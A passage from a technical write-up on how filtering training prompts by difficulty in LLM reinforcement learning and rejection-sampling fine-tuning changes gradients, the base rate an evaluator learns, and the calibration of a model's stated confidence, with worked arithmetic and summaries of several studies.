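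A simplified model of learning gives one reason for the difference. In this model, GRPO's weighting reaches a target pass rate in the fewest updates. However, if each update takes 1/p samples, where p is the prompt's pass rate, the weighting that needs the fewest samples overall is asymmetric.

These results seem to contradict Xiong and colleagues, who found that all-wrong groups did harm. The proportion of such groups may matter. Heckel and colleagues' Llama base model began with 1.3% accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, so all-wrong groups dominated the gradient, and the team had to ignore them for the first 50 or 100 steps. Training on an all-wrong group lowers the probability of the answers in it without identifying a better one, so that probability moves to whatever other answers the model might give. This should lower the model's confidence in its usual mistakes,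 which would help calibration, but neither team measured confidence.

### Bands that discard mixed groups

A narrower band than that of dynamic sampling discards groups that do have a gradient. Suppose a trainer samples eight answers per prompt and requires at least two to be correct. For a prompt with a pass rate of 0.05, the probabilities are

- no correct answers: 0.95^8 = 66.3%
- one correct answer: 8 × 0.05 × 0.95^7 = 27.9%
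- two or more correct answers: 5.7%

The last two lines are the mixed groups, which make up 33.7% of all groups. The rule discards 83% of them (27.9/33.7), all with a single success. These groups have a smaller standard deviation than groups with two or three successes, so the rule removes a slightly smaller share of the expected gradient, 79% with division by the standard deviation and 74% without.

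Davis and Recht give a general formula for rules whose advantages depend only on the number of correct answers, and it covers bands as well. Applied to this rule without the division, it multiplies a prompt's weight by

1 − (1 − p)^6

The factor falls from 0.98 at a pass rate of 0.5 to 0.74 at 0.2, 0.26 at 0.05 and 0.06 at 0.01. The band therefore changes the objective, most of all for the hardest prompts.

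Filtering discards the groups in which a correct answer gets its largest advantage, +2.65. Updates on these groups make a rare correct answer more likely relative to the model's usual mistakes. Without them, the model will tend to keep making those mistakes with the same probability, unless it learns to avoid them from other prompts.

An upper bound has the mirror-image effect. For a prompt with a pass rate of 0.95, requiring at least two wrong answers discards 83% of the mixed groups, each with a single wrong answer that would have received an advantage of −2.65. The model is therefore penalized less often for occasional errors on questions it usually gets right. High question-level confidence does not flag these errors, but removing them from training would do no harm if practice on harder questions corrected them anyway.

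### Refilled batches

Without refilling, fewer groups contribute to each update as the model masters its prompts. *First Return, Entropy-Eliciting Explore* (2025) notes that this shrinks the effective batch and makes the gradient noisier. If 44% of groups are unanimous, a trainer who wants 100 mixed groups has to draw about 179 prompts. Over the same number of steps, each prompt then contributes about 1.8 times as often as in an unfiltered run. If the replacements are drawn at random from the same pool, prompts keep their relative weights. But as prompts become too easy, fewer groups contribute in the unfiltered run, while the refilled run keeps filling its batches with prompts that still produce mixed groups. Comparing the two models' confidence after equal numbers of steps would therefore confuse the effect of the filter with that of more training.

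*ReToolSQL* (2026), which trains a model to write database queries, limits the extra work. It draws twelve times as many prompts as it needs and keeps mixed groups until the batch is full. If there are too few mixed groups, the empty places contribute zero.

When a batch covers several kinds of task, refilling also changes the mix of tasks. *Outside the Purview of the Reward* (2026) gives the rule that a task's share of the retained groups is proportional to its share of the prompts times the fraction of its groups that are mixed. A task's share can therefore rise as the model begins to solve it and fall once the model has mastered it. In *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026), a judge scored 70% of the prompts and right-or-wrong checks scored the other 30%. The filter kept every group the judge scored but discarded 35–49% of the others, which turned the 70:30 mixture into roughly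 80:20.

The filter didn't create the imbalance in what the model learned from, because the discarded groups would have had no reward gradient anyway. It replaced them with more prompts of both kinds, which made each step take 2.27 times as long as in a run that used only the judge, and the developers stopped after thirty steps.

Some ways of refilling the batch change the prompts' relative weights. With eight answers per group and no cap on redraws, redrawing answers to the same prompt, as Ellison and colleagues describe, would multiply the weight of a prompt with a pass rate of 0.1 by 1.8 and that of a prompt at 0.01 by 13. A prompt at 0.5 would gain less than 1%. *Yuan3.0 Flash* (2026) instead gives more weight to easier prompts. After dropping unanimous groups, it repeats the remaining prompts with the highest pass rates until the batch size is a multiple of the mini-batch size. If 300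 prompts remain and a mini-batch holds 64, the 20 easiest count twice.

### Penalties that act on every group

Many recipes add a KL penalty, which penalizes the model for moving its token probabilities away from those of a reference model, often the model as it was before reinforcement learning. Others add an entropy bonus, which rewards the model for spreading probability over more tokens. Neither term depends on correctness, so both still apply to unanimous groups, where they are the only source of gradient. If 44% of the groups in a batch are unanimous, the penalty applies to every group, but only 56% have a reward gradient. He et al. drop unanimous groups because, they argue, the growing relative weight of these terms can make training unstable.

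Dropping the groups could change the model's confidence in its answers. On a prompt that the model always solves, a KL penalty helps preserve the reference model's spread of probability over answers and wordings, and an entropy bonus widens the spread. Once the filter removes the prompt, nothing opposes the effect that training on other prompts has on the model's answers to it. This would harm calibration if the reference model was well calibrated and could improve it if not. *MCPO* instead adds a KL term for mastered prompts to limit how far each step can move the model on them.

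The issue does not arise in every training recipe. He et al. left out the KL penalty because it held back accuracy, but kept an entropy bonus whose strength adapts during training.

### Rewards for format and confidence

A unanimous group can also have a reward gradient if the reward depends on more than correctness. *DAPO*, for example, subtracts up to 1 from the reward of an overlong answer but filters only on correctness. Suppose all eight answers are correct and one loses 0.1 for its length. After division by the standard deviation, that answer gets an advantage of −2.65, the same as a wrong answer would get in a group with seven correct ones. The filter discards this strong signal about length. Rewards for following a required format can similarly vary within an all-wrong group.

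Confidence rewards matter most here. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, train models to state a confidence q after each answer, with the reward

R = z − (q − z)²

where z is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The second term is the Brier score. If an answer has probability p of being correct, the expected reward is p − p(1 − q)² − (1 − p)q². Its slope in q is 2(p − q), so the best report is q = p. The expected reward is then p², which increases with p, so the model still does best to choose the answer most likely to be right.

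Suppose half the answers in a group of eight come with a confidence of 0.6 and half with 0.9. If all eight are correct, the rewards are 0.84 and 0.99, the centred advantages are −0.075 and +0.075, and training raises the model's confidence towards 0.9. If all eight are wrong, the rewards are −0.36 and −0.81, the advantages are +0.225 and −0.225, and training lowers its confidence towards 0.6. A filter that drops all-correct and all-wrong groups removes both effects, whereas a filter on the variance of the total reward would keep them.

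Mixed groups still provide a training signal about confidence, but a less clear one. Suppose two of the eight answers to 17 × 24 are correct, one with a confidence of 0.6 and the other with 0.9, and the six wrong answers all have a confidence of 0.6. The first correct answer gets an advantage of +0.88 and the second +1.03. Because the first answer is correct, training strongly reinforces its reported confidence of 0.6, even though 0.9 would have been better.

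In *Blockwise Advantage Estimation for Multi-Objective RL with Verifiable Rewards*, Pavlenko, Golubev and colleagues (2026) give the solution tokens an advantage for correctness and the confidence-report tokens a separate one for the Brier score. The Brier advantage is centred on the average for answers with the same outcome, so the reports on the two correct answers get −0.075 and +0.075, just as they would in an all-correct group. To check the method, they estimated advantages by sampling 32 confidence reports for each fixed solution to 100 problems, and the same-outcome baseline came closest to those estimates. However, if a group contains only one correct answer, that answer is its own average and its confidence report gets no gradient, whereas an all-correct group would have provided eight reports to compare.

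A correctness filter also changes the best confidence to report on the prompts it keeps. With eight sampled answers per prompt, the retained answers to a prompt with a pass rate of 0.1 are correct 18% of the time, so a model that based its confidence only on the question would learn to report 0.18. It would get no training on prompts it always or never solves, so it would have to extrapolate from the rest.

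A filter could remove many of the questions that Damani and colleagues trained on. They had deleted both paragraphs needed for the answer from a third of their 20,000 factual questions, which should produce many all-wrong groups. For mathematics, they kept problems that a Llama model solved between 0 and 70% of the time, which retained the hardest problems and cut the easiest. They also dropped the division by the standard deviation. *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (2025) finds that this division biases the advantages even with a Brier reward, probably towards overconfidence.

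The Brier reward can also leave a mixed group without any gradient. *The Confidence Dichotomy* (2026) points out that the lowest reward for a correct answer and the highest for a wrong one are both zero, and both occur when the stated confidence is zero. If a model states zero confidence in all eight of its answers and only one is correct, all eight get the same reward. A filter on correctness keeps this group even though it provides no gradient. The paper warns that this may make learning sensitive to the training data. It proposes a reward that gives every correct answer at least 1 and every wrong one at most 0.

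### Why imitation is different

Rejection-sampling fine-tuning ignores wrong answers, so its gradient contains s₊ but not s₋. A prompt the model always solves therefore has a full gradient, and one it never solves has none. If the same answers are used for filtering and training, a filter that drops both kinds of prompt removes a large amount of training on the easy prompts and none on the hard ones.

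When the model always solves a prompt, the gradient raises the probability of the sampled solutions and lowers that of other correct ones, since the pass rate is already 1 and can't rise. Repeated passes over the same stored solutions strengthen this effect. Xiong and colleagues found that an online version of the method, trained only on correct answers, quickly reduced the entropy of the model's outputs. It learned faster than GRPO at first, but GRPO later overtook it. Dropping easy prompts stops this sharpening on them, but it continues on prompts the model often fails.

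How much a hard prompt counts depends on how the trainer combines the correct answers. If every correct answer in an online run has the same weight, training maximises the average pass rate. If the trainer first averages over the correct answers to each prompt, Davis and Recht show that the objective is close to the average of log p, where p is the pass rate, which *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats as the likelihood of the correct answer. A small gain at a pass rate of 0.05 then counts about 20 times as much as the same gain near 1. With eight samples per prompt, the factor is only 6.7, because the trainer has to skip the prompt when none of them is correct.

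## What dropping prompts does to the base rate an evaluator sees

The answers a model samples in training are labeled as correct or incorrect, so developers can also use them to train an evaluator. If the answers come from filtered batches, the proportion that are correct may be higher or lower than among the answers the evaluator will later judge. Developers can calculate this difference from the pass rates. The calculation isolates the filter's effect by keeping the model fixed, but it describes what an ideal evaluator would learn, and a real one may not learn the same thing.

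### Success rates in the remaining groups

Take a pool of 1,000 prompts, of which 500 are easy (a pass rate of 0.95), 200 are medium (0.5) and 300 are hard (0.02). The trainer samples eight answers to each and discards unanimous groups, as in dynamic sampling. A correct answer then survives unless the other seven are also correct, which has probability p^7. A wrong answer survives unless the other seven are also wrong, which has probability (1 − p)^7. For groups of size G, the share of surviving answers that are correct is

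m(p) = p(1 − p^(G−1)) / (1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G)

The denominator is the probability that a group is mixed. For an easy prompt, the numerator is 0.95 × 0.302 = 0.287 and the denominator is 0.337, so the ratio is 0.85.

| Prompts | True pass rate | Groups kept | Success rate in kept groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 easy | 0.95 | 168 | 0.85 |
| 200 medium | 0.50 | 198 | 0.50 |
| 300 hard | 0.02 | 45 | 0.13 |
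| All 1,000 | 0.58 | 411 | 0.60 |

The overall base rate hardly changes, rising from 0.58 to 0.60, but the success rates on easy and hard prompts both move towards the middle. This happens because a mixed group of eight contains between one and seven correct answers, so its success rate is between 0.125 and 0.875, however hard or easy the prompt.

Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased*, prove that discarding unanimous groups raises the average success rate for every prompt with a pass rate below 0.5 and lowers it for every prompt above 0.5, in both cases by at most 1/G. They are concerned that GRPO gives rare successes too little weight, but their formula for the shifted average also gives the success rate an evaluator would learn from the surviving answers.

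Sampling more answers per prompt reduces the compression. With 16 answers, the observed success rate is 0.91 on the easy prompts and 0.07 on the hard ones. With 64, the rates are 0.95 and 0.03, close to the true pass rates.

The compression affects only the answers that the filter used to decide which prompts to keep. If a developer samples new answers to an easy prompt that survived, 95% of them are correct again. An evaluator trained on new answers to the kept prompts therefore sees the true pass rates, though in a different mix of easy and hard prompts. This is usually the case after offline filtering, but an evaluator trained on the batches of an online filter sees the compressed rates.

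### Which way the average moves

If the pool instead has 800 easy, 100 medium and 100 hard prompts, filtering lowers the base rate from 0.81 to 0.73. With 100 easy, 100 medium and 800 hard prompts, filtering raises it from 0.16 to 0.37.

| Easy / medium / hard | No filter | Answers in kept groups | New answers to kept prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 / 200 / 300 | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.63 |
| 800 / 100 / 100 | 0.81 | 0.73 | 0.80 |
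| 100 / 100 / 800 | 0.16 | 0.37 | 0.33 |

In the mostly easy pool, new answers to the kept prompts have nearly the original base rate, so about four-fifths of the fall to 0.73 comes from compression and the rest from losing easy prompts. In the mostly hard pool, most of the rise comes from losing hard prompts.

A trainer can predict which way the average will move by comparing the share of discarded groups that are all-correct with the pool's base rate. Discarding them lowers the average if that share is higher than the base rate and raises it if the share is lower. In the first pool, the filter discards about 332 all-correct groups and 256 all-wrong ones, so 56% of the discarded answers are correct, close to the pool's 58%. The average stays nearly constant there only because the pool happens to have that mix of prompts. In the mostly easy pool, 86% of the discarded answers are correct.

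The filter removes 59% of groups from the first pool, and real pools lose comparable shares. Ellison and colleagues trained a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model without a filter and found that 54% of its groups were unanimous on mathematics and 63% on logic puzzles, averaged over the run. Bay and Yearick report that Llama-3.1-8B solved 7.2% of Big-Math problems in all 64 attempts and 4.0% in none. Together, those problems have a 64% success rate, so dropping only them would lower the base rate if the model's average on the whole collection was below 64% and raise it if the average was above.

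The gap also changes during training. In Bay and Yearick's simulated run, the share of unanimous groups rose towards 100% as the model mastered more prompts. When a model solves a prompt 99% of the time, the mixed groups of eight for that prompt have a success rate of only 87%. An evaluator that learns alongside the model would see about one wrong answer in eight on prompts where the model fails only once in a hundred attempts.

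Narrower bands pull the success rates on easy and hard prompts closer together. If the trainer keeps only groups with two to six correct answers, the success rates in the first pool become 0.74 on easy prompts and 0.26 on hard ones. The overall base rate is 0.53, and 85% of the kept groups come from medium prompts.

### Correcting for a changed base rate

When only the base rate has changed, a simple correction exists. It comes from Bayes' rule, which is easiest to use with odds, the probability that an answer is correct divided by the probability that it is wrong:

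odds after seeing the answer = base-rate odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how much more common the answer's features are among correct answers than among wrong ones. A score of 0.70 has odds of 0.70/0.30 = 2.33. If the evaluator learned it at a base rate of 0.5, where the base-rate odds are 1, the likelihood ratio is also 2.33. To use the score on a population with a different base rate, one replaces the old base-rate odds with the new ones:

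corrected odds = score odds × (new base-rate odds / old base-rate odds)

The same evidence from the answer can support strong confidence or strong doubt, depending on the base rate. At a base rate of 0.81, the new base-rate odds are 4.26, so the corrected odds are 9.9 and the score becomes 0.91. At a base rate of 0.10, the corrected odds are 0.26 and the score becomes 0.21.

*The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) proves this result for two classes, and *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities* (Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker, 2002) gives the version for any number of classes. The second paper's motivating example is a medical study that recruits equal numbers of sick and healthy people. A classifier trained on the study's data learns a base rate of 0.5 for a disease that may be much rarer among future patients.

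In one test, Saerens and colleagues trained a small neural network on equal numbers of examples from two artificial classes, then applied it to data in which one class made up 10% of the cases. Correcting the network's outputs using the true base rate raised accuracy from 90.1% to 94.0%.

The new base rate is often unknown, so they also propose a way to estimate it from unlabelled data. The method starts with the training base rate, corrects every score, takes the average corrected score as the new estimate, and repeats until the estimate settles. In the same test, it estimated the base rate at 14.7% when the true rate was 10%, and the corrected scores still gave an accuracy of 93.6%.

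Dal Pozzolo, Caelen and Bontempi (2015), in *When is undersampling effective in unbalanced classification tasks?*, reach the same formula from the side of sampling. In fraud detection, where genuine transactions far outnumber fraudulent ones, developers often delete genuine ones at random to balance the data. If they keep each with probability β, a score s learned on the balanced data corresponds to

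βs / (βs − s + 1)

on the original data. Keeping one genuine transaction in nine raises the share of fraud from 10% to 50%. With β = 1/9, a score of 0.70 becomes 0.21, as before.

The correction moves every score in the same direction and preserves their order, so it cannot change AUROC. Deleting examples before training can change AUROC because the classifier has less data and has to estimate different probabilities. Deletion spreads out the low probabilities, which makes them easier to rank, but the smaller sample makes every estimate noisier.

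Dal Pozzolo and colleagues derive a condition under which the first effect outweighs the second. In a simulated task with 5% positives, balancing the data raised the rank correlation with the true probabilities from 0.30 to 0.75 on the roughly 89% of test points that met the condition. On the other points, the correlation rose only from 0.75 to 0.78. A filter that deletes many answers could therefore improve an evaluator's ranking while harming its calibration.

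If the correction were valid for difficulty filters, the filters' effect on the average would be easy to fix and often small. A score of 0.70 learned on the kept groups of the first pool would become 0.68 on the full pool, 0.79 in the mostly easy pool, and 0.43 in the mostly hard one.

### Why one correction cannot undo the filter

The correction holds only for a pure prior shift, which Saerens and colleagues describe as choosing training examples only by their class. Elkan adds that deleting examples by a non-random rule can introduce bias if the rule is correlated with some property of the examples. Dynamic sampling's rule is correlated with difficulty. It keeps nearly every correct answer but only 13% of the wrong ones on a hard prompt, and nearly every wrong answer but only 30% of the correct ones on an easy prompt.

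Filtering therefore changes the kinds of error as well as their number. In the first pool, the share of wrong answers from hard prompts falls from 70% to 24%, while the share from medium prompts rises from 24% to 61% and the share from easy prompts from 6% to 15%. If errors on easy prompts are mostly slips in arithmetic and errors on hard prompts are mostly hopeless approaches, the kept groups will contain nearly all of the slips but only about one in eight of the hopeless approaches. For a verifier trained on these groups, multiplying its odds by a constant cannot make up for the missing examples.

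The constant is also wrong for most prompts. An evaluator might see only the prompt, recognise whether it is easy, medium or hard, and have learned the success rates in the kept groups. Correcting its scores for the change in the base rate from 0.60 to 0.58 multiplies all odds by 0.91. This lowers the score on easy prompts from 0.85 to 0.84, when the true value is 0.95, and on hard prompts from 0.13 to 0.12, when the true value is 0.02.

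Estimating the base rate from unlabelled answers is less accurate here than keeping the training value of 0.60. The true base rate in the full pool is 0.58, but the iterative method of Saerens and colleagues, applied to this evaluator, gives about 0.50. The method assumes that the full pool is a mix of the correct and wrong answers in the evaluator's training data, but no such mix has as many easy and hard prompts and as few medium ones as the full pool.

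For a single prompt, however, dynamic sampling does produce a pure prior shift. The eight answers are independent, so whether the other seven cause the group to survive has no bearing on what a correct or a wrong answer looks like. The exact correction multiplies the odds for that prompt by

(1 − (1 − p)^(G−1)) / (1 − p^(G−1))

which is 3.3 for the easy prompts, 1 for the medium ones and 0.13 for the hard ones. It restores the true pass rates of 0.95, 0.5 and 0.02. The easy and hard prompts need corrections in opposite directions, which is why no single factor works.

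*Class and subclass probability re-estimation to adapt a classifier* uses a similar model for data in general. It warns that corrections for changed class shares may fail when the data within each class also change, and assumes instead that each class consists of hidden subclasses whose shares change. Here, the classes would be correct and wrong answers, and the subclasses would be the levels of difficulty within each. *Recalibrating binary probabilistic classifiers* (Tasche, 2025) likewise analyses how recalibration to a target base rate depends on which assumptions about the shift hold. Knowing the new base rate is not enough to recalibrate without an assumption about what else has changed.

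The correction for each prompt requires its pass rate, which the developer has to estimate from few samples. With an online filter, it is easier to train the evaluator on all the groups, including the discarded ones, because the trainer has already generated and graded them. The model's own update can still use only the mixed groups. This agrees with Elkan's general advice to learn from the data as given and adjust afterwards, when the probabilities are used for decisions. After an offline filter, the developer can reuse the answers from the initial grading round, although these come from an earlier version of the model or from another model.

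### Evaluators that can read difficulty

A good evaluator may not depend much on the pool's average success rate. If it can identify easy questions from the prompt, it can use the success rate for easy questions, and changing the number of them in the pool will not affect it. This is the best response to the concern about base rates, and the arithmetic for the first pool largely supports it.

An evaluator that ignores the prompt and always reports the filtered average of 0.60 has a Brier score of 0.244 on the full pool. The evaluator that recognises the three levels of difficulty scores 0.088, even though it learned compressed success rates. It would score 0.080 if it had learned from all the groups. Recognising difficulty therefore improves the score far more than compression worsens it.

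The evaluator that uses difficulty still compresses its scores. They are about ten points too low on easy prompts and eleven points too high on hard ones, which gives it an ECE of 0.08, against 0.02 for the constant report. The constant report would therefore look better in a study that measured only ECE.

A probe can partly predict a prompt's difficulty before the model writes an answer. *On Calibration of Large Language Models* (Yang et al.) describes pass-rate probes with mean squared errors between 0.022 and 0.047 across three models, or typical errors of 0.15 to 0.22. These errors are larger than 0.125, the greatest shift that dynamic sampling can cause with groups of eight. An evaluator that cannot tell two prompts apart has to give them the average success rate of similar-looking prompts, so its estimates still depend on the mix of prompts in its training data.

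Platt scaling can also reduce compression after training if labelled answers from the full pool are available. It fits a logistic regression from an evaluator's scores to the outcomes. *Using Platt's Scaling for Calibration After Undersampling* describes it as a popular way to calibrate models after undersampling and examines its limitations. In the first pool, multiplying the log odds by 1.9 would turn the compressed scores of 0.85, 0.50 and 0.13 into 0.97, 0.50 and 0.03, which are close to the true rates.

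This recalibration works because the evaluator in the example sees only the prompt. If it also saw the answer, the same multiplication would exaggerate the evidence from the answer, which the filter had not compressed. The recalibration would have to adjust the evidence from the prompt and from the answer separately.

The kept groups contain no prompts with a pass rate of exactly 0 or 1. An evaluator trained on these groups has to extrapolate to such prompts from very hard and very easy ones, whose success rates appear to be 0.13 and 0.87. If it relies on these figures, it will give an unanswerable question at least a one-in-eight chance of a correct answer.

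### Value functions, verifiers and rankings

Evaluators differ in how much they rely on the prompt and the answer, and the base rate matters less when the evidence in the answer is more decisive. A calculator can check whether 17 × 24 is 408 without using how often the model gets it right. If an answer's features are 1,000 times as common among correct answers as among wrong ones (a likelihood ratio of 1,000), the probability that it is correct is 0.99 at a base rate of 0.10 and above 0.99 at 0.81. With a likelihood ratio of only 2.33, the probabilities are 0.21 and 0.91, as calculated earlier.

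A value function is at the other extreme when an answer begins. It is a network that predicts the expected reward from the prompt and the answer so far. Some reinforcement-learning algorithms use this prediction as their baseline, whereas GRPO uses the group's mean reward. Before the first token, the network has only the prompt, so the right prediction is the prompt's pass rate. As the answer grows, the evidence in the text can outweigh what the prompt suggests.

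If a value function learns only from groups of eight attempts that include both successes and failures, it will predict a pass rate of 0.13 for the hard prompts. This is the correct average for those groups, and it may serve well as a baseline in training. But it is too high to use when deciding how many attempts to give a new hard question, a use of pass-rate estimates that Yang and colleagues also study. A pass rate of 0.13 implies a 90% chance that at least one of 16 attempts will succeed, while the true pass rate of 0.02 implies a 28% chance.

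A learned verifier, which reads a finished answer and estimates the probability that it is correct, lies between these cases. It depends most on the base rate when it cannot follow the reasoning or check the result. An error in its probabilities then matters if it uses a fixed threshold. Suppose accepting a wrong answer is four times as bad as rejecting a correct one. By Elkan's rule for choosing the decision with the lower expected loss, the verifier should accept answers with a probability of at least 0.8. If it was trained at a base rate of 0.5 and now judges answers with a base rate of 0.81, it will reject an answer that it scores at 0.70, although correcting for the new base rate raises that probability to 0.91.

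How far real verifiers behave this way has to be measured. Correcting a judge's estimate of the overall accuracy of a set of answers requires a different formula, which uses the judge's error rates.

An evaluator doesn't need the base rate to choose the best of several answers to one prompt, because the prompt's base-rate odds multiply every candidate's odds by the same factor. The order of the candidates depends only on their likelihood ratios, so even a badly compressed verifier could pick the right answer from a group. The base rate does matter when comparing answers to different prompts. An answer to an easy prompt may rank above an answer to a hard one only because of what the evaluator has learned about the prompts. AUROC over a whole test set mixes both kinds of comparison.

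Reward models trained on pairs learn only the first kind. The usual model gives each answer a score r and sets the probability that answer a is better than answer b to

P(a better than b) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(a) − r(b)))

If both answers respond to the same prompt, adding the same constant to both scores leaves this probability unchanged, so training doesn't teach the model how often answers to the prompt are correct. When each pair consists of one correct and one wrong answer from the same group, dropping unanimous groups removes no pairs, because their answers are all correct or all wrong. A narrower difficulty band does remove pairs, mostly from very easy and very hard prompts.

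This independence has a drawback, because the scores have no fixed zero point across prompts. A score of 2 may mean a probable success on one prompt and a probable failure on another. To turn the scores into probabilities, a developer has to fit them to labelled answers. The probabilities then depend on the base rate of those answers, and if the answers come from filtered groups, the compression affects the probabilities too.

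A model's stated confidence resembles a value function's first prediction if the model gives it before reasoning, and a verifier's score if the model gives it afterwards. In both cases, the filtered base rate directly affects stated confidence only if training includes a target for confidence, such as the Brier reward of Damani and colleagues. In plain GRPO, the advantages in each group sum to zero regardless of how many answers are correct, so the update doesn't directly train the model to expect success at the filtered rate.

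## Experiments on fine-tuning with rejection-sampled answers

Rejection-sampling fine-tuning could change a model's confidence by dropping unsolved prompts, by discarding wrong answers, or just by training the model to imitate the remaining text. The most direct evidence comes from a small study that trained a model to state its confidence, first on filtered questions and then without the filter.

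### How hard prompts drop out

*DART-Math* (Tong, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) measured how much rejection sampling biases a dataset towards easy problems. It examined part of MetaMathQA, a popular training set whose developers had sampled new answers to the MATH training problems and kept the correct ones. The set contained no new answers for 51.1% of the problems at Level 5, the hardest level in MATH. Level 5 has the most problems of the five levels, but it supplied only 10.5% of the new answers.

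More sampling largely closed the gap. DeepSeekMath-7B-RL, a small mathematics model, solved about 90% of 500 test problems at least once when it made over 100 attempts at each. Tong and colleagues used it to build two datasets of about 590,000 answers each. For one, they aimed for 40 correct answers per problem. For the other, they set each problem's target in proportion to the model's failure rate on it, from at least one correct answer for the easiest problems to 192 for the hardest. After about 150 million samples, over 95% of the problems had reached their targets.

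Llama-3-8B averaged 35.2% on six mathematics benchmarks after training on a set of the same size built with ordinary rejection sampling, compared with 38.7% for the equal quotas and 39.7% for the quotas that favoured hard problems. The gains for a 70-billion-parameter Llama model were below one point. When Tong and colleagues increased coverage alone, by adding one correct answer for each hard problem that ordinary sampling had missed, accuracy on MATH barely changed.

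These results are all accuracies, because the study did not measure calibration. Every version of the data contained only correct answers, so training included more hard problems but no examples of failure. *Dual-Phase LLM Reasoning* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses a schedule that takes less compute, drawing two samples per problem, then ten for the problems still unsolved, then 100 for those that remain. A problem with a pass rate of 0.02 has a 4% chance of entering the data after the first round and a 90% chance after the third. This paper also judges the result by accuracy.

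### Training stated confidence on filtered questions

In *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, Cacioli (2026) trained Gemma 3 4B, a small instruction-tuned model from Google, to state a confidence percentage after each answer. Cacioli registered the protocol and the rules for judging it before collecting any evaluation data. Before this training, the model gave near-maximum confidence 97.7% of the time on 1,000 held-out general-knowledge questions from TriviaQA and was right 57.2% of the time.

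To make the training data, Cacioli had the model answer 2,000 other TriviaQA questions ten times each, then converted the number of correct answers to each question into a confidence target. The target was 5% for no correct answers, 15% for one, 25% for two, and so on up to 90% for nine and 95% for ten. Each training example consisted of the question, the model's most frequent answer and the target. Cacioli then trained the model for three passes over the data using LoRA, which leaves the original weights fixed and trains a small set of added ones.

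The registered protocol kept a question only if its most frequent answer was correct, so that the model would not learn to write wrong answers. This filter kept 1,107 questions. It always keeps questions with ten correct answers and removes those with none, so the rest of the retained distribution can be calculated from the totals.

| Correct answers out of 10 | Confidence target | All questions | Kept by the filter |
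|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 95% | 963 | 963 |
| 1 to 9 | 15% to 90% | 308 | 144 |
| 0 | 5% | 729 | 0 |

The filter therefore removed only hard questions, and 87% of the questions it kept had the same target. After training on them, the model ranked its right and wrong answers no better than chance. AUROC fell, with a 95% interval for the change from −0.077 to −0.027. Under the registered rules, the project should have stopped there.

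Cacioli then dropped the filter and trained on all 2,000 questions with the same settings. This run was exploratory, because the registered protocol did not include it.

| | Before training | With the filter | Without the filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC of stated confidence | 0.554 | 0.509 | 0.774 |
| Accuracy | 57.2% | 49.6% | 49.7% |
| Answers with near-maximum confidence | 97.7% | 98.4% | 49.8% |
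| AUROC with shuffled targets | – | 0.501 | 0.501 |

The paper estimates the gain in AUROC at 0.168 (interval 0.132 to 0.203), which is smaller than the difference between the two scores. Even so, stated confidence now ranked answers better than a measure based on the model's token probabilities (AUROC 0.701). The paper also reports an AUROC of 0.999 for ten-sample consistency, but this measure counts correct answers and so requires the answer key.

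After training, the model almost always stated one of two confidence values. It stated 5% for 494 answers, of which 22.3% were right, and 95% for 498 answers, of which 77.1% were right. Cacioli did not calculate ECE, but these figures imply about 0.18. Before training, ECE must have been above 0.3, because the model stated near-maximum confidence on almost every answer and its accuracy was 57.2%. Calibration therefore improved, though the model was overconfident in the answers it rated at 95% and underconfident in those it rated at 5%.

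### Whether the second run isolates the filter

Cacioli attributes the failure to the filter and calls the problem "label-entropy collapse". Most targets were 95%, so the model could fit the data by always writing 95%. This explanation is plausible because the trained model did almost exactly that. Cacioli also concludes that removing low-confidence examples guarantees failure, but results from one model and one random seed can't support a claim that strong. The paper describes the entropy of the filtered targets as near zero, although 13% of the retained questions had targets other than 95%.

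The unfiltered run does not isolate the filter's effect. It restored 893 questions with mostly low confidence targets, but it also trained the model to write its own wrong answers to those questions and used 81% more examples. A random sample of 1,107 examples from the full 2,000 would have kept the amount of training equal. The shuffled control, in which Cacioli assigned the confidence targets to questions at random, shows that learning the format was not enough, but it cannot separate the effect of the low targets from that of the wrong answers that came with them.

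Accuracy fell by 7.6 points with the filter and 7.5 without it, so the wrong answers seem to have done little extra harm. The filter was meant only to protect accuracy, and it had no visible benefit there, although the additional data may have hidden some damage.

The model seems to have learned mainly question-level confidence. Cacioli divided the questions into easy, medium and hard groups and found no reliable improvement in ranking within these groups. AUROC changed by +0.176 on hard questions (interval −0.214 to 0.374) and by −0.233 on medium ones.

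Results on MMLU, a multiple-choice test absent from the training data, are harder to interpret. Training on real targets raised accuracy from 54.2% to 77.4% and AUROC from 0.535 to 0.616, while the model trained on shuffled targets stayed near the starting values. But only 66 of the shuffled-target model's 498 responses were parseable, compared with 470 for the real-target model. Tidier formatting may therefore explain much of the apparent gain in accuracy.

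A two-sided filter that dropped every question with zero or ten correct answers would have left Cacioli with 308 questions, with targets spread from 15% to 90%. The targets would not have collapsed to one value, but the model would have had 85% less data and no examples at either extreme. The experiment is therefore evidence against removing the hardest questions when training includes a confidence target. It doesn't test models trained on answers alone.

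### Keeping failed questions and changing their labels

A trainer can keep the questions a model fails and label them as failures instead of dropping them. In *R-Tuning*, Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2023) asked each model every training question once, then trained it on the reference answers, adding "I am sure" where the model had been right and "I am unsure" where it had been wrong. Ordinary fine-tuning used the same questions and answers without the added words, so the comparison varies the labels but not the prompts.

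Average precision is high when correct answers have higher confidence than wrong ones. Its mean over six datasets was 76.0% for LLaMA-13B with the added labels and 71.7% without them. For LLaMA-7B, the scores were almost equal, at 69.1% and 68.9%. On three sets of unanswerable questions, LLaMA-13B refused to answer 96–98% of them after R-Tuning and 2–12% after ordinary fine-tuning.

A variant labeled "unsure" the half of the questions on which ten sampled answers disagreed most. On familiar types of question from ParaRel, a set of factual questions, the 13-billion-parameter model had an ECE of 0.064, against 0.228 for ordinary fine-tuning. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because the first uses the model's probabilities for its answer and for being sure, while the second uses agreement among ten samples.

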